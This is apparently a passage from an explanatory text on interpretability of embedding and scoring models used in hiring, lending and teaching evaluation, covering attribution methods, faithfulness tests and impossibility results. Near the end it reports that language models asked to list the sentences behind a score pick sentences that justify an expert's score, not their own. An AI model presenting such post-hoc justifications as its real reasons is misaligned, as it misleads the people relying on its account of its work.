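Pair attribution starts from the score the employer already uses, or something close to it. Suppose we can divide each entry of the CV's embedding among the CV's words, and write cᵢₖ for the part of entry k that belongs to word i. Write dⱼₖ for the same thing in the advertisement. The contribution of a pair of words is then

Aᵢⱼ = cᵢ₁dⱼ₁ + cᵢ₂dⱼ₂ + … + cᵢₕdⱼₕ

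where h is the number of entries. Adding up all the pairs gives the dot product of the two embeddings. In the toy example, the parts are simply the word vectors.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, find the parts by applying integrated gradients to every entry of the embedding, with a text of meaningless padding as the baseline. This means multiplying the average rate of change by the distance moved from the baseline. A table of such rates is a Jacobian, so the method is called integrated Jacobians.

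The table adds up to the score only if the reference text scores 0 with every other text. Möller and colleagues arrange this by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding. The reference's embedding then has length 0, which makes its cosine undefined, so they use the dot product instead. They then fine-tune the model to work with these changes.

They describe the drop in agreement with human similarity ratings as modest, because the best adjusted model scored 85.9 on a scale up to 100, against 87.6 for the unadjusted one. But those scores are for cosines, and the table breaks down the dot product, for which the adjusted model scored 82.6. The dot product of a text's embedding with itself also need not be 1. According to Opitz and colleagues, a later version of the method works on unmodified models and its results correlate well with those of the exact version, but its tables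 are approximations.

In practice, even the exact method often attributes the score to vectors inside the model rather than to the input words. With 50 steps, the table for the ninth layer of the best model added up to within about 0.005 of the score. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps, and the tables for earlier layers were still inaccurate after 2,500. Vectors in the ninth layer already contain information from surrounding words, so using them has part of the same problem as ColBERT. Another model gave fairly accurate tables even at the input.

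BiLRP finds the parts in a different way. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced it for the dot product of two neural network outputs, and Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted it to modern language models. It starts from one entry of the embedding and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it divides a neuron's value among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

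Rⱼ = sum over k of (qⱼₖ / sum of q over all inputs to k) × Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the amount assigned to neuron k in the later layer, and qⱼₖ is how much neuron j contributed to neuron k. The method repeats this calculation for every entry in both texts' embeddings. With embeddings of 768 entries, this took about two minutes per pair of sentences on the researchers' hardware.

BiLRP needs no retraining, but it simplifies the model by treating attention weights as fixed. These weights set how much each token draws on the others, and in the model they depend on the text. BiLRP may therefore give too small a contribution to a word that mattered because it directed attention to another word. The pairs' contributions also don't quite add up to the score, because the network's built-in constants affect the score but aren't assigned to any word.

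To check the results, Vasileiou and Eberle trained a model to count the nouns two sentences share, so they knew which pairs it should use. BiLRP's tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, compared with 0.67 for a direct comparison of token vectors.

Möller and colleagues call their attributions "provably correct" because they add up to the score. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because someone could credit the toy CV's whole embedding to "nurse" and none to "manager", and the table would still add up to 0.95. Checking the total rules out some bad tables, but it doesn't show that the method divided the embedding fairly among the words.

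### The words that these models use

Möller and colleagues applied their method to 1,000 pairs of sentences. The largest 5% of word-pair contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of the word pairs. A CV of 600 words and an advertisement of 300 form 180,000 word pairs, so if the pattern holds for longer texts, a list of the ten strongest matches could be a very misleading explanation of the score. It would also leave out the negative contributions, of which there are many.

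The largest contributions came mostly from nouns and verbs. Vasileiou and Eberle found much the same, and also found that models often relied on the same word appearing in both texts. On biomedical sentences, pairs such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancers" contributed most in two of their three models. This worked well for similar sentences, but all three models were worse at recognising dissimilar ones. In one model not trained to judge similarity, the strongest pair was the two end-of-sentence markers, which would mean nothing to an applicant.

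Matching nouns is risky when a small word reverses the meaning. Opitz and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that similarity models don't account enough for negation. In one, most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. A CV that says "no experience of managing staff" might therefore match a management job quite well. The models in these studies are older than those recruiters can use now, and the test sentences weren't from CVs, so an employer would need to test its own system for this problem.

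### What a score of 0.95 means

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that some cosines are arbitrary in linear models whose training determines the dot products but doesn't fully determine the embeddings. In the toy example, we could double the first entry of every CV embedding and halve the first entry of every job embedding. The CV becomes (2, 1) and the job (0.4, 1.6). The dot product is still 2.4, but the cosine drops from 0.95 to 0.65. If training depends only on dot products, neither cosine is more correct than the other, so an applicant shouldn't read 0.95 as a 95% match.

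Models trained on the cosine itself don't have this particular freedom. But many of them, including the one that Yashwant and colleagues trained, learn only to pick the right CV for a job out of a small group. The probability of picking CV i is

exp(τsᵢ) / (exp(τs₁) + exp(τs₂) + …)

where s is a CV's cosine with the job and τ is a constant. With τ = 20, a right answer at 0.60 and a wrong one at 0.50 give a probability of 88%, and so do 0.90 and 0.80. Training rewards the gap between the two, so it doesn't determine what a good match should score.

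Yashwant and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They compared three set-ups on thousands of candidate-job pairs in France. MPNet and EmbeddingGemma are embedding models. The match score runs up to 100 and also takes the keyword ranking into account. As a separate check, the language model GPT-4.1 rated each candidate's fit without being shown which set-up had found them.

| Set-up | Mean match score | Match score of 60 or more | GPT-4.1 rating above 80 |
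|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, French text | 59.3 | 38.3% | 35% |
| EmbeddingGemma, English text | 52.7 | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma, also trained on job data | 73.5 | 95.0% | 45.6% |

The set-up with the lowest match scores found better candidates than MPNet, at least according to GPT-4.1's ratings. Training EmbeddingGemma on job data raised its mean match score by almost 21 points but hardly changed the ratings. An employer with a cut-off of 60 would have rejected 94% of candidates before this training and 5% after it. GPT-4.1 isn't a recruiter, and its ratings may be wrong, but Yashwant and colleagues are surely right that nobody should compare match scores from different models.

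Even within one model, the cosine only weakly predicted who got further in the hiring process. In samples of 512 applications, its correlation with the outcome was between 0.07 and 0.21. A successful applicant had a higher cosine than an unsuccessful one 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Outcomes also depend on things like candidates dropping out, so these figures probably understate how well the cosine measures fit.

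The problem is worse for models whose embeddings all point in similar directions, because even unrelated texts then get high cosine similarities. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check for whether a given model's cosines are reliable.

An applicant can learn more from a comparison with someone else's score for the same job. Suppose a second applicant's CV contains only the word "nurse", and her cosine is 0.45, all of it from "matron". The first applicant got 0.55 from "matron" and 0.40 from "manager". The second applicant is behind by about 0.1 on "matron" and 0.40 on "manager", so she scored lower mainly because her CV has nothing to match "manager". Although the two CVs contain different words, the employer can compare their scores on each word of the advertisement because both are for the same job. As with the lender's two permitted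 methods, the answer depends on whom the employer chooses for the comparison.

### Changing one detail of a CV

Anyone who can run the system can test a counterfactual by changing a detail in the CV and scoring it again. If the applicant in the toy example replaces "manager" with "supervisor", and the model gives that word the vector (0.6, 0.8), her cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.80. The model would rank her lower for describing the same experience differently.

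Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, use this idea to look for discrimination. Language models wrote 100 CVs with no personal details for each of five jobs, then produced a neutral version of each CV and nine variants with different personal details. The neutral candidate is a young man with a French name who lives nearby, speaks only French and has no disability. The audit ranks the CVs by cosine similarity, using a version of EmbeddingGemma trained on job data.

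The average score rose slightly for all nine variants, by 0.001 to 0.007. The rankings changed more. For the variant that described older women with a disability, candidates moved by an average of 5.3 places out of 100. Across the variants, 8% to 16% of the people in the neutral top ten dropped out of it. When many CVs have almost the same cosine similarity, a tiny change in score can change who gets an interview.

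The design makes it hard to say what caused these changes. Every variant differs from the neutral version in at least two ways, so no result can be attributed to age, sex or disability alone. Language models also rewrote the CVs and may have altered the descriptions of people's skills. The researchers propose to check for this by measuring how much the cosine changes, but the audit uses the same measure to detect bias, so a change could come from either bias or altered skill descriptions. A better control would be to rewrite the neutral CVs without changing any personal details and measure how far the candidates move.

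The rankings also compare each candidate only with others who have the same variant. If mentioning a disability lowered everyone's cosine by 0.1, nobody's rank would change, although in real life a disabled applicant would fall behind applicants without a disability. Such a drop would show up in the average score, which didn't fall. That may be partly because a language model summarises each CV under headings such as role and skills before it is embedded, which could remove many personal details. The CVs are synthetic and the audit doesn't test a system in use, so the results don't show that any real recruiter's software is fair.

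### A match score with visible factors

A developer can also give the cosine a smaller role. *JobMatchAI* (Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) describes a job-matching system whose final score is a weighted sum of six factors, each between 0 and 1.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Skills | 0.35 |
| Experience | 0.25 |
| Location | 0.15 |
| Salary | 0.10 |
| Cosine of the embeddings | 0.10 |
| Company preferences | 0.05 |

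The model is linear, so each factor's contribution is exact. Raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.04 to the total. Users can see all six factors and change the weights with sliders. A language model then describes the result in a few sentences. It receives the six scores and the links between skills that support them, but not the CV or the job advertisement, and it can't change the score.

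Vyas and colleagues checked 95 of these descriptions. None contained an unsupported claim, and 86 of the 91 that should have mentioned a weakness did so. But only 67 of the 95 named the factor that contributed most to the score. That share was 94% for strong matches and under 60% for the rest, where the language model tended to focus on weaknesses. The check looked for keywords, so it may have missed some indirect mentions. Still, the language model left out the most important factor in many cases, even though it was given the exact numbers. A user can find what counted most by reading the six scores instead.

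The factors can be wrong. The program that reads CVs keeps only the skill with the highest confidence from each one. It is right 94% of the time, but finds only 12% of the skills in the CVs. Keeping three skills per CV raised that to about half and slightly improved the ranking. If the program misses enough of an applicant's skills to lower her skills factor from 0.8 to 0.2, her total falls by 0.21. The explanation "low skills match" would then describe the calculation correctly but be wrong about her. She could spot the mistake because the system shows her the profile it extracted, whereas a cosine score alone would give her nothing to check.

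The six factors also explain only the last stage. Earlier stages search for jobs by keywords, embeddings and links between skills, and only about 35% of the relevant jobs reached the top 100 results. The system provides no explanation for jobs that a user never sees. Twenty people who tried it rated the explanations 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, but none of them were recruiters, and the study didn't compare the system with a version without explanations.

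### Scores that applicants never see

None of these explanations helps an applicant who doesn't know she has a score. In January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold, a hiring software company, in Kistler v. Eightfold. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and scores how well they match a job without telling them or letting them correct mistakes. They argue that this makes its reports consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also governs credit scores.

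The claim is about disclosure, so it doesn't depend on how Eightfold calculates its scores, which may not involve cosines at all. If the argument succeeds, applicants could see what a company holds about them and dispute it, as borrowers can with a credit report. Someone whose report left out a nursing qualification could have it added, but the report wouldn't necessarily show how much the omission had lowered her score.

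## Deletion tests and tests with a known answer

Anyone with a scorecard's points table can check an explanation by adding up the points. A neural network has no such table, so researchers usually test an explanation by deleting whatever was identified as important. They also try explanation methods on models simple enough that the right answer is already known. Both kinds of test can give misleading results, and the methods that do well on one don't always do well on the other.

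### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together a benchmark from seven collections of texts in which people had highlighted the evidence for the right answer, such as the phrases that make a film review positive. The benchmark has two measures of faithfulness, which both use the probability that a model gives to its own prediction:

comprehensiveness = score for the whole text − score without the cited words

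sufficiency = score for the whole text − score for the cited words alone

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.80 chance of being positive, and an explanation cites six of the review's words. The score falls to 0.35 without those words and to 0.70 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good, and despite its name, sufficiency is better when low, because a low value means the cited words nearly reproduce the score.

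An explanation that cited the whole review would do very well on both measures, so a fair comparison has to control the number of words. For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They do the same with words in random order. These are their results for film reviews, with a model built on BERT. The last column shows how well each ranking matches the words that people highlighted, where 1 is a perfect match.

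| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both measures of faithfulness, although the words it picked matched people's highlights hardly better than random words did. Attention weights matched the highlights best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. So the most plausible method may not be the most faithful, although LIME was both on a collection of sentence pairs.

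### Words that can replace each other

Deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to any review that contains "superb" or "wonderful" and 0.2 to every other review, and one review contains both words. Deleting either word alone leaves the score at 0.9, which suggests that neither matters, but deleting both lowers the score to 0.2.

An explanation that cites only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is as bad as if it had cited an irrelevant word. Shapley values avoid this problem here. They give each word 0.35, half of the 0.7 difference, when the baseline is a review with neither word.

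Conversely, deletion tests overcount when a score depends on having two features together. In Merrick and Taly's example, a removals company hires only men who lift well. Deleting either sex or lifting ability lowers such an applicant's score from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to 2, although the total to explain is only 1.

### Retraining after removal

A review with half of its words missing is also unlike anything in the model's training data, so its score may fall because the text is strange rather than because the missing words were important.

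Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier correctly classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way classified 63.5% correctly. Most of the information was still in the altered photographs, so the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs like these.

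Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains five new classifiers from scratch on the altered images. The lower their accuracy, the better the explanation method was at finding informative pixels. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the explanations of 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random.

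Retraining doesn't help with words that can replace each other. A new model trained on reviews without "superb" will learn to rely on "wonderful", and its accuracy may hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest removing more and more of the input until accuracy drops suddenly.

A bigger objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR's results mainly indicate whether a method finds the key features of the data set. Hooker and colleagues concede that the models differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model too.

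Hooker and colleagues' demonstration shows why the objection matters. They created data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the other twelve. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed high until all twelve were gone. They count this as a success for retraining, because the ranking was wrong. But their formula puts the same noise into all 16 features, so the original model could use the twelve to subtract noise from the other four, as with the suppressors in brain recordings. If it did, the drop in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected the model's reliance on the twelve, and retraining hid that reliance.

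ROAR is therefore better suited to a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information than to a refused applicant, whose score came from the original model.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a method can improve its ROAR result while losing all information about the model. In a simplified version of their example, the inputs are two coin flips and the label is the result of the first. Suppose a bad model relies on the second flip. A faithful method selects the second flip, but a new model trained without it can still use the first and get every case right, which is the worst possible ROAR result. A method that always selects the first flip, whatever the model does, gets a better ROAR result because removing that flip lowers the new model's accuracy to 50%.

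They found signs of the same problem in image classifiers. Blurring an explanation can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely reason is that blurring makes ROAR remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed and 28% when a random rectangle of the same size was removed, although neither choice used the classifier. This may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects.

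### Randomising the model

Another check changes the model instead of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing the model's weights with random numbers, or training the model on shuffled labels, and measuring how much the explanations change. If a lender shuffled all the points in its scorecard and the explanation of a refusal stayed the same, the explanation couldn't have been describing the scorecard.

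Hooker and colleagues use an edge detector as a control. It is certain to fail this check because it highlights the outlines in a photograph without using the classifier, yet the result can still look like a sensible explanation. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with watermarked cats and dogs, the networks had learned different things but the explanations barely differed.

Passing the check proves much less than failing it. A method that reported every contribution with the wrong sign would pass easily, because its output would change whenever the model changed.

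### Checking explanations against known coefficients

Testing an explanation method on a model whose workings are known can catch wrong signs. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regressions on several public data sets and compared six explanation methods with the right answer for each model. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases from a home-equity credit data set with 23 features. The first column of figures is the share of the most important features that the method got right. The second compares the method's order of the features with the correct order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

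| Method | Top features in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient of noisy copies) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.002 |

SHAP did little better than random, which is odd because its values for a linear model follow from a simple formula. This seems to be because the benchmark uses the model's coefficients as the right answers. The gradient of a linear score is its list of coefficients, so the gradient always gets a perfect result. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's distance from the average, which measures something different. Integrated gradients normally multiplies by a distance too, so its perfect result suggests that the benchmark used a version without that step.

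A two-feature model of default risk shows the difference. Suppose an applicant has an average number of bankruptcies and 2 units more debt than average.

| | Bankruptcies | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3 | 1 |
| Applicant's distance from the average | 0 | 2 |
| SHAP value | 0 | 2 |
| Change in score if the feature rises by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fall in score if the average replaces the feature | 0 | 2 |

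A benchmark that treats the coefficients as the correct answer would score SHAP as wrong for ranking debt first, even though debt better explains why her risk is above average.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much the predicted probability changed when they altered the features that each method ranked highest. The change was 0.076 for gradients and LIME, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random features. This may not be independent support for the first result. If the alterations are small shifts, altering the features with the largest coefficients will change the prediction most, as in the fourth row of the table. Replacing features with their averages favours SHAP, as Chen and colleagues found with Lending Club loans. How the features are altered can therefore determine which method looks most faithful.

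A perfect result on a logistic regression is weak evidence that an explanation method will work on other models. A linear model responds to a feature in the same way everywhere, so a gradient taken at one point describes the whole model. The support vector machine in the earlier loan example had a different gradient for each applicant, and a neural network usually does too. Agarwal and colleagues have no known correct explanations for the neural networks they trained on real data, so they can test explanations of those networks only by altering the input.

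Artificial data might seem to solve this, because researchers can decide which features determine the label. But if the label depends on features A and B, and these are correlated with C and D, a model may learn to use C and D and still be accurate. A faithful explanation would then name C and D, and the test would mark it wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by generating data in separate clusters with independent features, and prove that any accurate model has to use the intended ones. Real credit records aren't like that, so a method that succeeds on this data could still fail on them. (Researchers can also plant a cue in a real input and check whether the explanation mentions it.)

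### When explanations disagree

People who use these methods at work often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

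Nearly all of them ignored differences in the numbers themselves, because LIME and SHAP use different scales, and looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues used these criteria to define measures such as feature agreement, the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If three features appear in both methods' top five, feature agreement is 0.6. OpenXAI uses the same measure to compare an explanation with the right answer.

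In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Two methods can give different results without either being wrong. In the bankruptcies and debt example, the gradient and SHAP rank different features first, and both are exact. The data scientist has to decide whether to explain the effect of a small change or the gap between this applicant and the average one. But if two methods are supposed to answer the same question and they give a feature different signs, at least one must be wrong.

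### What contributions can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that using a feature's contribution to predict what would happen if the feature changed can be no better than guessing. For example, even if income added 1 to an applicant's score, more income might not raise the score further.

The two models below use only income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. A higher score is better for her.

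| Income | 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 1 (applicant) | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Score from model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Income is the only feature, so it accounts for the whole difference between the applicant and the baseline, and its contribution is 1 in both models. A small rise in income would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B, so nobody could tell the direction of the change from the contribution.

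The theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. One is completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score of the baseline. The other is linearity, meaning that if the features don't interact, each feature's contribution depends only on its own part of the model. The theorem also needs some assumptions:

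- The feature can take a range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline includes some cases a little outside the range she is asking about.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and bend differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size normally qualify.
- The person reading the explanation has only the contributions to go on.

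For any contribution and any behaviour near the applicant, Bilodeau and colleagues can then construct a model that has both. Suppose someone uses a rule for reading contributions and correctly answers "rising" at least 70% of the time for every model whose score rises with income. For models whose score falls, the rule can't guarantee that they will correctly answer "falling" more than 30% of the time. Someone who ignored the contributions and answered "rising" at random 70% of the time would do just as well.

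Linear models are exempt because each input changes the score at a constant rate. If raising income by 1 adds 1 to the score, it does so from any starting point. This is another reason why success on a linear model need not carry over to a neural network.

The theorem is about the worst case, but the problem also occurs in ordinary trained models, which a lender is more likely to use than one like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested whether explanations could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the five tabular data sets, but no method did much better than guessing on the three image data sets.

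The contributions in the table are still correct. Income did add 1 relative to the baseline in both models, and the table is a faithful answer for someone who wants to know only that. To find out what a higher income would do, the lender should run the model with a higher income. Testing one change to one feature takes little compute, but broader tests can take much more. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs, if the check is to detect over 90% of sensitive models and raise no false alarms.

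The theorem relies on models that can behave in complicated ways for inputs unlike the applicant's. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that separate contributions can't represent certain very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes giving the whole group a single contribution, much as a lender might report "revolving credit" instead of its separate parts.

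### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) deals with a different use of explanations, ranking features by their importance to the whole model. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, are strongly correlated. If a lender trains the same kind of model twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training, one model may rely more on income and the other more on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models is then wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the two features as tied.

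The proof is hardly longer than that, and a computer has checked it. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging the importance of each feature over at least 25 models. In their tests, the order of two features then changed less than 1% of the time. The drawback is that features of equal importance are tied.

This is good advice for a company that wants to know which features matter in general. It doesn't suit a refused applicant, because only one of the 25 models scored her, and the average may misrepresent that model. Her explanation can be faithful even if another training run would have led to a different one, though she might reasonably object to a refusal that depended on the random numbers used in training. The problem is smaller for scorecards, because fitting an ordinary logistic regression twice to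 the same data normally gives the same coefficients.

### When the measures disagree

Measures of faithfulness can also disagree. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a language model to predict from a case's text whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then compared several ways of picking out the words that led to each prediction.

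They adjusted sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the model's score on a blank text. In the film review example, suppose a blank text gets 0.30. Removing everything then lowers the score by 0.50. The cited words alone score 0.40 more than the blank text, so normalised sufficiency is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, and higher is now better. Removing the cited words lowers the score by 0.45, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90.

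The researchers also measured how well the model predicted the Court's decisions from the cited words alone, and from the text with those words removed. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.77 on the full texts.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1, cited words only (higher is better) | F1, cited words removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
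| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

MaRC is clearly best on the first two measures, attention weights on the third and LIME on the fourth. When the researchers retrained the model after removing words, as in ROAR, attention weights came first and ISR beat MaRC. A developer could therefore justify using any of at least three methods by choosing a measure that favors it.

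Part of the disagreement comes from how the methods work. MaRC searches for a short selection of words that is both sufficient and comprehensive, and it does well on those measures, as expected. For each text, ISR tries several methods and keeps the words whose removal changes the prediction most. This favours comprehensiveness, but ISR's sufficiency is hardly better than random. The methods also select different amounts of text, which the first two measures don't fully correct for. A good result is more convincing on a measure that the method wasn't built to optimise.

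A legal expert also read the words that MaRC and ISR had selected from ten cases. For seven of MaRC's ten selections and nine of ISR's, the expert found that the words neither supported the conclusion nor were enough to reach it. Many were fragments such as "000 . 8 . on 28". The selections may still be faithful, because the model may have relied on such fragments. If it did, the explanations have revealed a serious fault in the model, which a method that produced more sensible passages could have hidden.

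### Why a rating is not a test

Asking a language model whether an explanation is faithful might seem easier than running tests, which take a lot of resources and disagree with each other. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations of four kinds of model from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness. For faithfulness, GPT-5.4 rated how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning.

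GPT-5.4 couldn't check whether an explanation was true of the model, because it couldn't run the model or look inside it. Its prompt described the task and the data, named the type of model and the explanation method, and included the explanation. For explanations of a single prediction, the prompt also gave the prediction and some of the feature values. Suppose two neural networks make the same prediction for a customer, one because of her contract and the other because of her age. An explanation that gives her contract as the reason is true of the first network and false of the second, but the prompt is the same for both, so GPT-5.4 has no basis for rating the true explanation higher.

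Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings of SHAP and LIME explanations with the results of a deletion test, which removed features in order of importance and measured the change in the model's output. The correlation was −0.13, so explanations that did better on the test got slightly lower ratings, if anything. Deletion tests have their own faults, so the correlation alone doesn't prove the ratings wrong. But differences between explanation methods accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings. The prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating the method's reputation.

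The ratings did correlate at 0.75 with one measure of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. Stability is also different from faithfulness, since an explanation that gave debt as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable.

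The paper's main evidence for GPT-5.4's ratings is that they agree with people's. Forty-eight participants rated explanations for one telephone customer, and across 32 average ratings the correlation with GPT-5.4's was 0.69. But the participants couldn't examine the models either, so this agreement is evidence about how plausible the explanations seem. GPT-5.4's ratings may also match people's opinions better on some questions than on others. When the question was how much an explanation would help someone take the right next step, the correlation was −0.89, though this is based on only four explanations.

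To test whether such ratings reflect faithfulness at all, the researchers could swap the explanations of two models that make the same prediction for different reasons and see whether the ratings fall.

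## Language models that score classroom teaching and cite their evidence

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) swapped explanations between models and judged them by deletion tests instead of ratings. Their models score the feedback that teachers give to pupils, and each score comes with a list of the ten sentences that supposedly mattered most. They conclude that SHAP's lists are more faithful than those of language models, but their results support a narrower claim.

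### Two ways to get ten sentences

The transcripts come from more than 1,600 mathematics lessons in American elementary schools, cut into 6,005 segments of about 15 minutes. One expert rated each segment from 1 to 7 for quality of feedback, which is high when the teacher asks probing questions, builds on pupils' answers and clears up misunderstandings. The researchers used 4,775 segments for training and 1,230 for testing.

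Eight of the models are versions of BERT and its relatives, fine-tuned (trained further) on the experts' ratings. Each turns every sentence into a vector v, adds up the vectors using attention weights a, and applies a linear formula:

score = w·(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) + b = a₁(w·v₁) + a₂(w·v₂) + … + b

The score has one term per sentence, much as SMER's score has one per word, although a sentence's attention weight generally depends on the other sentences. SHAP then assigns each sentence a contribution to the score.

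The other nine are language models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen families, and were not trained on the ratings. One prompt contains an example segment for each mark and a request for a whole number from 1 to 7. A separate prompt contains the score, the numbered sentences and a request to list, in order, the ten that influenced the score most.

The second prompt attributes the score to an expert, although a model gave it, and directs the language model to concentrate on things relevant to the rubric, such as questioning. The language model is therefore picking sentences that would justify an expert's score rather than explaining its own, and a good answer could name sentences that had no effect on the score it gave.

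### Scores no better than a constant

Giving every segment the same middling score would produce an average error of 0.96 points. The best fine-tuned model, DeBERTa V3 large, also has an average error of 0.96, and the others range from 0.97 to 1.00. Its squared error is about 3% lower than that of a constant score (1.31 against 1.35). Its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.16, compared with 1.14 for the experts' scores, so it gives almost every teacher about 4.1.

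The language models use more of the scale but make larger errors, ranging from 1.02 to 1.98. Some of this error comes from strict scoring. Qwen3 235B, the largest Qwen model in the study, gives an average score of 2.80, compared with the experts' 4.22, so its errors would be large even if it ranked the lessons sensibly.

These errors don't invalidate the deletion tests, because an explanation can be faithful to a bad model. But a teacher can't learn much about her feedback from the sentences that moved her score from 4.0 to 4.1. Automated scoring of teaching can be better than this. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (2025) reports that models built on sentence embeddings matched expert ratings more closely than earlier models did, across 25 aspects of teaching.

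### Deleting the sentences one at a time

Bueno and colleagues deleted the ten sentences in order and had the same model score the segment again after each deletion. If f₀ is the original score and f₁₀ the score after ten deletions, the average change per deletion is

[(f₀ − f₁) + (f₁ − f₂) + … + (f₉ − f₁₀)] / 10 = (f₀ − f₁₀) / 10

This average, the study's main measure, depends only on the first and last scores because the scores in between cancel out. It was largest for Qwen3 235B, at 0.0388, followed by BERT large at 0.0329, so the total falls were 0.388 and 0.329 points.

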